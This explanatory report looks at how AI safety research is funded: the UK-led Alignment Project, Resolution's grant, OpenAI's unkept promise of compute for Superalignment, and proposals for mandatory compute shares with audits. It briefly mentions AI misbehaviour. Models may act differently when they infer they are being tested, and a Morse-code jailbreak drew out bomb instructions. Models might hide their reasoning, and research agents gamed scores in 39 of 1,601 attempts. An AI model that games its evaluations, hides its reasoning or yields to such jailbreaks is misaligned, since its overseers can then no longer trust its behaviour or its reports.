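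The benefit of a safety project is roughly the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage the disaster would do and the fraction of the risk the project removes. So if one expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%, the second will value the same project 100 times as highly, even if they agree about everything else. Better evidence about what AI systems can do might narrow the gap, which is a good reason to fund assessments of those systems early. But by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to prepare. Monitoring and incident reports should help with both present harms and loss of control, so they are an easy place to start. A fund that supported only these would neglect work such as corrigibility research, which tries to ensure that powerful systems let authorised people correct them or shut them down.

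Researchers also disagree about whether theory or experiments on current models will be more useful. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research because it can support opposite conclusions equally convincingly. For example, one could argue that more capable models will be harder to trick, or that attackers will improve just as fast. In their data, more capable models were worse at resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards, which neither argument would have established in advance. Ren and colleagues still accept that theory can help identify future problems.

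Experimental results, however, may not apply to later systems. *AI in 2025 gestalt*, a review of that year's progress, warns that new approaches could make much of the safety work on Transformers irrelevant, though some methods have been surprisingly robust. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. The evidence from Ren and colleagues is a good reason to prefer experiments where they are possible, but it is weaker evidence about systems nobody has built yet, where theorists hope to be useful.

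Funders must also choose between spreading their money across many proposals and concentrating it on a few. Say a fund has $10 million and two proposals. One would produce benefits worth 10 with all the money and 7 with half of it, the other would produce nothing, and the fund doesn't know which is which. Splitting the money guarantees a benefit of 7. Backing the reviewer's favourite gives an average of 6.2 if the reviewer is right 62% of the time, but 8.7 if the reviewer is right 87% of the time. So the fund should split its money when reviewers are unsure and concentrate it when the choice is clear.

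Two things complicate funding a varied portfolio of projects. Some projects achieve nothing below a minimum size, because experiments on large models need a lot of compute. Projects can also be less varied than they look. Ten projects that all rely on a model's written reasoning will fail together if models learn to hide how they reach their answers, much as CEPI's vaccines could fail together if they all targeted the same part of a virus.

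### Which safety goals can researchers test?

AI safety researchers often have nothing as easy to measure as a wheat harvest or the number of meningitis cases. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, current tests often fail to measure abstract properties such as deception, and cannot rule out harmful behaviour. Researchers discovered only after one model's release that it gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. AI systems can also behave differently when they infer that they are in a simulation, so test results may not show how they behave in real use.

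Narrower goals are more like the crop and vaccine trials. The table gives examples based on methods that the *Singapore Consensus* and Ren and colleagues describe.

| Goal | A possible test | What success would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Resist attempts to defeat safeguards | Try attacks the developer has not seen and count the successes | Attacks nobody has thought of |
| Express the right amount of confidence | Check whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time | Unfamiliar questions |
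| Keep dangerous knowledge out of a model that anyone can download | Train the model on harmful data and see whether the knowledge returns | Longer or cleverer retraining |
| Detect hidden faults | Plant a fault and ask auditors to find it | Faults that arise on their own |
| Make a program follow its specification | Prove mathematically that it does | Whether the specification is what people need |

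A fund could reward progress on any of these goals, as long as someone other than the applicant ran the test and kept its details secret. The goals are also hard to meet. In 2025, a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data often undid the best protections for downloadable models.

AI systems are already good at research when there is a score to improve. The best methods from Chen and colleagues' AI agents beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, compared models with 24 experts at designing experiments for eight problems typical of frontier AI development. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used its experimental compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt.

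For testable goals, a fund may soon achieve more by paying for compute and independent tests than by paying more people to look for methods. Human researchers may be more useful on questions that have no reliable test, such as whether people could keep control of systems much more capable than themselves. Reviewers will also find proposals on these questions the hardest to rank.

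## What has pooled international money for alignment research achieved?

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is the nearest thing alignment research has to an international fund. Its first round paid for 60 projects but could not afford all the promising research it attracted. Results are only starting to appear, so nobody can yet tell whether they will make AI systems safer. The institute promised a second round for summer 2026 but later said one was unlikely this year. Meanwhile, a philanthropic funder has promised more than four times as much money to one non-profit, which some of the people who ran the Alignment Project helped start.

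### Sixteen backers, but not quite one pot

The project opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British research agencies, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute and several others had joined, bringing the total to £27 million and the number of backers to 16, counting the UK institute. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the increase.

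The Alignment Project is only partly a pooled fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each backer to also score applications by its own criteria. Canada seems to have spent its money on Canadians. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, announced that two of its projects had won money from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, as part of a group of four Canadian researchers funded by the Alignment Project. CGIAR's early donors kept similar control over their money. This control probably makes it easier to recruit governments, but it leaves the Alignment Project with less money to award purely on merit.

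Seven advisers guide the Alignment Project's direction and research focus. They include a Google DeepMind researcher as well as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first grants. The application guidance doesn't give advisers a part in scoring proposals, so Bengio's position may not have affected the decision. Still, the project would be easier to trust if it published who had stayed out of which decisions.

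### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It chose between them in five steps:

1. Applicants described a problem and their solution in up to 500 words. They also listed what they would produce, what it would cost and their most relevant earlier work.
2. The institute judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team was likely to deliver it.
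3. It shortlisted 101 proposals. Each applicant on the shortlist then had about four weeks to improve the plan with a "research sponsor".
4. Expert reviewers and a panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals.
5. The winners receive their money monthly, after they report progress, and submit a final report at the end.

The 60 winning projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and about one in 13 won a grant. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

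The original timetable allowed a week for the first cut, between the deadline and the shortlist, or more than 110 applications a day. That is probably enough time to reject the weak ones. The final choice was harder. In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, researchers comparing proposals that had already passed a quality filter agreed about as often as they would have by chance. A second panel choosing from the same 101 proposals might well have picked a rather different 60.

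Paying in arrears protects public money, but it favours established institutions. A team that spends £40,000 a month has to cover the first month from other funds, which a university can usually do but a new non-profit may struggle to. The institute allows payment in advance only in exceptional cases.

### What the grants pay for

LawZero is using its grant to develop a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to be safe by design. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should evaluate claims without pursuing goals of its own. Another part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it.

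Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, work on the rules around AI systems. Their project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences. They also study "memory design", which may offer ways to control AI that have no human equivalent, because a company can make an AI system forget a conversation but can't do the same to an employee.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Training can end in many different solutions, and it is hard to predict which one a standard optimiser will reach. Their method follows a known probability distribution, which could make the result easier to predict and eventually to influence. But they will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. A change that did so would help capabilities research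 too, and the project's five criteria don't include measuring such side effects.

The Alignment Project built its research agenda around areas that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. This is steering in the sense used here, and it seems to have cost little. Bergemann and Morris are experts on the theory of incentives and information, so applying it to AI is a small change of topic for them, the kind that Myers found scientists make most readily.

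Papers had begun to appear by September 2026. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studies a method for shaping a model's behaviour partway through training, before the final adjustments. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, both paid for it, so it is hard to say what either made possible alone. The researchers used AI, under their supervision, to help devise and run the experiments. If that becomes normal, safety funders may be able to fund more research without hiring many more people, which would weaken Goolsbee's worry that the money mostly raises salaries.

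A paper is a modest result if it doesn't change how any company trains models. Resolution, a non-profit co-founded by former members of the project's team, argued in its launch announcement that existing non-profits working on alignment theory had not yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. Its founders had an interest in showing that a new organisation was needed, but they also knew the field well.

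### Compute for researchers outside the companies

AWS offered the project's researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If one chip costs $3 an hour, the full amount would pay for about 255 chips running for a year. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers outside researchers free time on 80 chips of an older type. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives credits of up to $50,000 for safety research on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

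Compute grants have produced the clearest claim so far that funding made possible work that would not otherwise have happened. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) states that the work was "made possible only" by the UK AI Security Institute, which provided access to Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol. The claim is believable because a small non-profit would have struggled to rent a supercomputer, although people tend to be generous when they thank a sponsor. The researchers also used free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade results.

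Credits pay for experiments, but they don't give researchers access to the inner workings of a company's best model. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that some work is still easiest inside a company, such as research that needs this access in full. Irving once thought most of the safety research he wanted to do was of this kind, but he now calls that view "a bad take". He argues that company safety teams tend to try a narrow range of approaches, which leaves plenty for outsiders to work on.

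Outsiders' access to models could still get worse. Resolution expects companies to keep some of their strongest models private for long periods and share them only with organisations that have good security. A university group with a £450,000 grant probably couldn't afford that level of security.

### Why was there no second round in the summer?

In February 2026 the UK government announced that a second round would open that summer, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave the same timing. The institute later wrote in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

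Money may be part of the explanation. The first round awarded the whole £27 million, so a second would have needed new donations. The project had also lost some of the people who ran it. Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, left in 2026, for family reasons, to move back to California and start a non-profit, though he planned to stay on as an adviser. Several members of the institute's alignment team joined him. Their departure could easily have made a second round harder to run, but no published evidence shows that it caused the change of plan.

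The institute has not named a direct replacement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security. The fund opened in March 2025, before the Alignment Project, and also covers subjects such as cyber-attacks. It would be a smaller and less specialised alternative for a researcher who planned to apply in summer 2026.

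### Resolution's $160 million

The new non-profit launched in June 2026 as Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*) and was soon renamed Resolution. It combines researchers from the institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Irving is its cofounder and chief scientist, according to an interview with him on the podcast 80,000 Hours.

In July, Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $160 million. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the total, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now.

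Resolution plans to work on several approaches to alignment at once, because its founders don't think any single one is likely to succeed. It aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years and plans to automate much of the research with AI. Its main argument for one large organisation is speed, since researchers in the same building can learn from each other every day. Separate groups that share ideas every six months would have only six chances to do so if AI far more capable than people arrives in three years.

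The decision was also fast, taking six weeks from the first conversation with Coefficient to the confirmed grant. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to announce its first grants, but it had to recruit backers and compare 800 applications. An open competition takes longer, but it lets a funder find people it has never heard of.

Concentration has other drawbacks. The directors of Resolution's research areas will have a lot of freedom, but they all report to Irving, and a single donor can end the whole programme. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its hiring may worsen the shortage. It pays well above the norm for universities and non-profits, so other safety groups may have to raise salaries to keep their staff. It plans to pass on a small part of its grant to researchers elsewhere, which should help a little.

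Resolution isn't an international body, although some of its staff work from London and Melbourne. Its founding shows how easily a publicly funded team can move to a private donor. Some of the British government's experts in choosing alignment research now work mainly in Berkeley.

### The institute network and the UN panel

Governments already have two other international bodies concerned with AI safety, but neither funds much research. One is the international network of AI safety institutes, which connects government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body shortly before the network's first meeting. The institutes do research, develop standards and help governments cooperate. Those in Britain, the United States and Japan had no power to regulate.

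Each institute holds its own research money. As of 2024, Britain had committed £100 million until 2030, Canada C$50 million, and the United States $10 million for 2024 and 2025. These sums paid for staff and testing as well as research, and they may have changed since. The network helps the institutes agree on methods and avoid duplicating work, but each government decides what its own institute spends.

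The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI and report to governments every year, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate science. The panel does not fund new studies, so it could influence funders only by pointing out gaps in research, as the Singapore list does.

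### Small sums beside company spending

The table compares the Alignment Project with some other grants and one company's costs, in millions of dollars. The figures for Redwood Research and FAR.AI, another safety non-profit, come from Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) and from *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Anthropic's costs are the sum of the revenue and operating loss reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

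| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| The Alignment Project's first round | about 36 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | 36 |
| Promises to FAR.AI in 2025, from several funders | over 30 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | 160 |
| Anthropic's operating costs, July to September 2026 | about 17,600 |

Sixteen backers together raised about as much as Coefficient gave to Redwood alone. Anthropic's costs were about $190 million a day, so the Alignment Project's whole budget would have covered them for under five hours and Resolution's grant for less than a day.

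Most of those costs had nothing to do with safety. But if a company like Anthropic spent even 5% of them on safety research, the fraction that Gan's model assumes for compute, that would be about $880 million in three months, or 24 times the Alignment Project's budget. Outside funders therefore can't match what companies could spend, but they can pay for work that companies neglect and for researchers who are free to criticise those companies.

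Philanthropic money is growing quickly. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. The Alignment Project is a small part of this funding. So few grantmakers could share the same blind spots, as Kochi feared in malaria research.

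### When donors' wealth depends on AI companies

Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to Stan. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list on the stock market. If 1% of the money went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, about 11 times the Alignment Project's budget.

Anthropic listed in November 2026, so half of Berger's condition has been met. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above it (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, 2026). A donor who holds such shares, worth $10 billion at the offer price, and gives away 5% of their value each year would give $500 million at that price, $725 million at the December price, and about $360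 million if the shares then halved in value.

Coefficient promised Resolution its current grant before Anthropic's listing, so that grant doesn't depend on the listing, though the next one might. Resolution hopes to raise more from several sources, and its announcement mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the wealth that the listing would create.

This arrangement has some merit, because when AI companies do well, they usually build stronger models faster, and safety research then needs more money. But a fall in share prices would not make existing models safer, and it could cut the budgets of the people studying them.

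Donors who hold shares in AI companies could also lose money because of research they fund. Resolution intends to publish evidence that alignment is hard, if that is what it finds, and has chosen to stay independent of the companies partly so that it can speak up. Convincing evidence of this could lead to new restrictions and lower the value of AI shares. Many donors may accept the loss, since they give because they take the danger seriously. A fund would still be safer with some income from governments, whose budgets depend less on AI companies, although governments can also withdraw suddenly, as CGIAR found in 2025.

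### How much of the research is additional?

There is good evidence that larger donations allowed the Alignment Project to make more grants. In a social media post, Irving (2025) wrote that the team had about 100 very promising applications and needed another £13 million to £17 million. The project's total funding then rose by £12 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's contribution as paying for more projects that reviewers had already vetted, with no influence on the selection. At the average grant size, OpenAI's money paid for about 12 projects and the whole increase for about 27.

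It is harder to know whether those projects would have gone ahead anyway. Applicants to the Challenge Fund must propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but the Alignment Project's criteria include no such test. Asking applicants would reveal only a little, because they have a reason to claim they need the money.

The institute could learn more from the 41 shortlisted proposals that won nothing. They reached the same stage as the winners, and their applicants had the same offer of help from a research sponsor. The institute could follow them up, as Mancuso and Broström did with losing applicants in Sweden, and find out in a year or two how many went ahead, how large they became and who paid for them. The comparison would be imperfect because reviewers preferred the winners. But if Baig and colleagues are right about how much reviewers disagree, many of the losing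 proposals were probably about as good as the winners.

Experienced grantmakers differ on how scarce good projects are. Favaloro, who was making grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, once wrote that the funder had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Where that is true, several funders will compete for the same projects and each will add little. Irving's 100 promising applications suggest that good projects are less scarce, perhaps because the Alignment Project advertised to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists who had never applied to a safety funder. Hazell argues that grantmakers such as Coefficient have a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise exist, in part because they look for founders themselves. This is plausible, but Hazell is a grantmaker himself and may be biased.

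Resolution will be harder to assess because there are no rejected applicants to compare it with. Its founders were already working on alignment at the institute and at Timaeus, so the grant's effect is only what they achieve together, with more staff and compute, beyond what they would have achieved separately.

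## Could AI companies be made to spend more of their compute on safety?

Governments could probably make AI companies move compute into safety research, as long as auditors can see what the companies use their chips for. It is less clear how much the extra compute would improve safety. The sums involved are far larger than any fund's. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A quarter of that is $12.5 billion, about 350 times the first round of the Alignment Project.

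### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised that, over the following four years, this work would receive 20% of the compute the company had secured so far.

OpenAI's safety team never received anything close to the 20% of compute it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who were quoted anonymously in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI divided up its compute every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between those allocations, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech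 Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. It also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Stein-Perlman warned that this fixed amount could become quite small by comparison as compute use grew exponentially. OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. The table shows how the team's share would shrink if total compute started at 100 units and tripled every year.

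| Date | Total compute | Share if the team has 20 units | Share if the team has 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

OpenAI might even have kept its promise with the 1% to 2% in the New Yorker's report, if the promise is read in the way most favorable to the company. OpenAI later said the promise had covered safety work across the whole company, not just this team, and outsiders couldn't check that either. The team's compute seems to have depended on who could argue for it. Kahn's sources thought the team lost the only member with enough influence to do so when its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left.

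### A minimum share, with the results published

A law could fix some of these problems by requiring each company to spend a set share of its current compute on safety and sending in auditors to check. The AI Futures Project proposed this in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Its example minimums are 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and the government would adjust them as it measured how fast models were improving.

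A 25% minimum would be a big change for at least one company. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, Gan reports. The company also uses compute for things other than research, so by this estimate safety received less than 6% of the total, and the minimum would more than quadruple that share.

The AI Futures Project would count compute toward the 25% if the company published all the code and outputs it produced, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to decide whether each project improves safety or capabilities, which researchers have struggled to do. A company could still use this compute to look for a better training method, but it would have to share the method with its rivals. Outsiders could also read the results and notice if hardly any of them concerned safety. Other companies could use, for free, safety research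 that would otherwise have stayed private.

Having to publish is less of a deterrent for a company that is behind and has few secrets to lose. Published capabilities research would also still help everybody, including companies in countries without the rule. The rule would need exceptions, because tests of what a model knows about biological weapons are safety research, but publishing all the results could be dangerous. Somebody would have to decide which projects may stay secret, and companies would want that exemption for their most valuable work.

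The minimum shares are one of four options in the proposal. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. Another would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In principle, the AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance per month of human extinction or a similar disaster, but it admits that this would take longer to prepare and depend on subjective assessments. Compute shares are cruder, but an auditor can check them by counting chips, without having to agree with the company on the probability of disaster.

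### How to check what the chips are doing

Almost any rule for slowing AI development would need these audits, according to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Auditors cannot confirm that a company is following a restriction unless they can account for all its chips. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model in its own research, and to conditional rules such as IFP's risk threshold. A conditional rule would burden companies little if the danger never appeared, but auditors would need to be able to account for a company's chips before it reached the threshold.

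Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the accounts would work:

1. The company logs every job that its chips do, including the hours, the type of chip and who started it. For research jobs, it also records the code and data.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
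3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It adds descriptions of about 30 projects that it has classed as non-capabilities research, choosing them at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The common unit is needed because chips differ so much in power. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, and 250 of them are old ones, each a quarter as powerful as each of the rest. If the company gives its safety team all the old chips, the team has 25% of the chips but less than 8% of the compute.

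The random sample makes it risky to describe a large project misleadingly. If each draw is independent, a project that uses 10% of the non-capabilities compute has a 96% chance of appearing in a sample of 30. A project that uses 1% has only a 26% chance, but it would almost certainly appear at least once in a year of fortnightly reports.

Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53, a California law, requires from frontier companies, then move them to documents with heavier penalties for false statements, such as financial reports. They think a basic audit would be too weak once companies were under strong pressure to evade it, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even then.

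The accounts do not yet exist in this form. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool, without assessing each job separately. Its 6% figure for safety came from researchers' best-effort labels.

### An example with invented figures

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) use hypothetical percentages to show how an imaginary company's compute might change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
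|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Customer use that also helps train models | 2 | 1 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The starting point is at least plausible. According to estimates Gan collected, research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025.

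In the example, most of the compute taken from capabilities work goes to customers, whose share rises by 32 percentage points, while the share for research outside capabilities rises by only seven. The November proposal would therefore mainly slow AI development, with more safety research as a secondary benefit. The August proposal would give safety more than twice as much compute.

The two proposals also treat some alignment research in opposite ways. Dean and Larsen count a project as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Grading each step of a model's reasoning, for example, can improve both. The August rule would count such a project toward the safety minimum if the company published it, while the November rule would count it against the company's allowance for capabilities research. The stricter definition is harder to abuse, but it discourages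 safety research that also makes models more useful, which includes a lot of alignment research.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They say this would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster and that governments should use the year to agree on something more durable. They are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

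### Who should give up the compute?

Larsen and Dean would take compute from capabilities research and give most of it to customers. Gan asks whether it might be better to take it from customers. In his model, one company divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research for 18 months, while its models go from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. Stronger models are more dangerous. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes everything afterwards less dangerous. If *H* is the total danger over the period, the chance that people lose control of AI is

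1 − *e*⁻ᴴ.

A regulator tries to minimize this chance without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount or delaying any new capability by more than a year.

Moving a unit of compute to safety removes about 25% more danger if it comes from capabilities research than if it comes from customers, because safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capabilities research finishes. Which choice removes more danger for the same loss of service therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use. The table shows how much danger each choice removes per unit of service that customers lose.

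| Customers' share of compute after the 18 months | Taking compute from customers | Taking it from capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45%, as before | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The regulator should take compute from customers, and also from capabilities research if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the compute.

A company that already spends a lot on capabilities research loses less time when it gives some up. In Gan's model, once that research takes more than 64% of compute, taking compute from it delays the company less than taking it from customers, however many chips customers could use later. Anthropic may have passed that point in 2026, when at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, but that share also includes free users and the company's internal use. Under other reasonable assumptions about how quickly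 extra compute loses its value to customers, the 64% threshold becomes 43% or 240%, and a figure above 100% means that capabilities research should always give up some compute.

Cutting capabilities research delays progress by less than one might expect, because total compute keeps growing and research speeds up only with the square root of its compute. If the company cuts capabilities research to a fraction *f* of its original share, its models reach the final level after

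12 log₂(1 + 1.83/√*f*) months.

Halving the share of compute moves the finish from month 18 to about month 22. Cutting the share from 66% to 15%, as Larsen and Dean's company would have to, moves the finish to about month 27. That delay of about nine months is reasonably close to their estimate of a year, but the two estimates aren't independent, because Gan took several of his assumptions from the AI Futures Project.

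### From 75% to 51%

Gan finds that moving compute from customer service to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces this to 5% by the time its models are halfway to the final level. Doing the research early helps because the knowledge then protects against nearly all of the later danger. If the company instead keeps about 15% of its compute in safety throughout, with the same total loss of service, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 58%.

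These numbers show what follows from a set of assumptions, which Gan states clearly:

- The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. If the chance starts at 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. The plan roughly halves the total danger in both cases.
- Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance from 75% to 40%. This is a judgement about how fast researchers learn, and it makes safety research quite powerful.
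- The danger ends after 18 months. If it continues and fades only as safety knowledge grows, a similar plan with a constant share leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%.
- There is only one company, and the regulator can see and enforce how it uses its compute.

The third assumption probably matters most. An AI system that outperforms every expert might help solve the remaining safety problems, but it might also be the most dangerous system anyone has built.

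### Does more compute produce more safety?

Gan also had to assume how much safety researchers learn from extra compute. Half of their learning needs no compute of its own, for example because it comes from watching how customers use existing models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If *s* is that share in percent, and 5% is normal, researchers learn

½ + ½√(*s*/5)

times as fast as usual. Raising the share from 5% to 25% therefore multiplies the compute by five but makes learning only 62% faster.

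Better evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents do the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment. If agents can replace some of them, a company could use compute to do more safety research without finding more people. Wen and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap between that approach and training on correct answers. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

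*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information.

1. For each problem, four agents reviewed the existing research. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked that the code matched the paper and that the method neither used test data nor copied a stronger model.
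3. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests. It rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again.

The best methods improved all ten behaviours. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents that optimised for a single test did not find a method that worked more generally, so variety in the tests was important. A company that used its safety compute to raise one well-known score might also fail to find a method that works more generally.

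Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers on seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. The comparison favors the agents, since they could pick the best of about 150 attempts while the humans could not test and revise their ideas. But in practice, most of the agents' advantage is that they are cheap enough to make 150 attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, while each human researcher was paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

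In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved model scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This test is closer to what companies need, which is for today's models to help align stronger ones.

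If each problem costs under $1,000, a company with $12.5 billion to spend on safety could repeat the main experiment more than ten million times, far more than the number of well-defined safety problems. Extra compute would be more useful for failures that appear only when a large model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues expect each attempt to solve these to take much longer, and warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

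The agents also need a score they can try to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of tasks without clear criteria for success, where people cannot easily check an agent's work. Even agents that mean no harm could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. Even with clear scores, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a lucky result. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

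So more compute probably improves safety, but mainly on problems that researchers can already measure. It would help less with the questions that most worry Bowkis and colleagues, which still depend on people's judgement.

### Relabelling, waste and rivals

Publication and random samples both make it harder for a company to relabel other research as safety. Better classification would also help a regulator choose the right share. In the cases Gan tested, a regulator who did not know how productive safety research was chose a share that left the risk at most 0.15 percentage points higher than necessary. A regulator who did not know whether safety research also speeds up capabilities could leave the risk 5.9 points higher than necessary.

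A quota could also waste compute. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and a new law gives them four times as many chips. They may not have four times as many good experiments, so some will run larger versions of experiments that were already big enough. Companies could give spare compute to outside researchers, who now depend on credits worth far less, or use it to run agents. The government could also raise the minimum gradually. That would reduce waste, but Gan found that safety research does the most good early, so a slow start would also lose some of the benefit.

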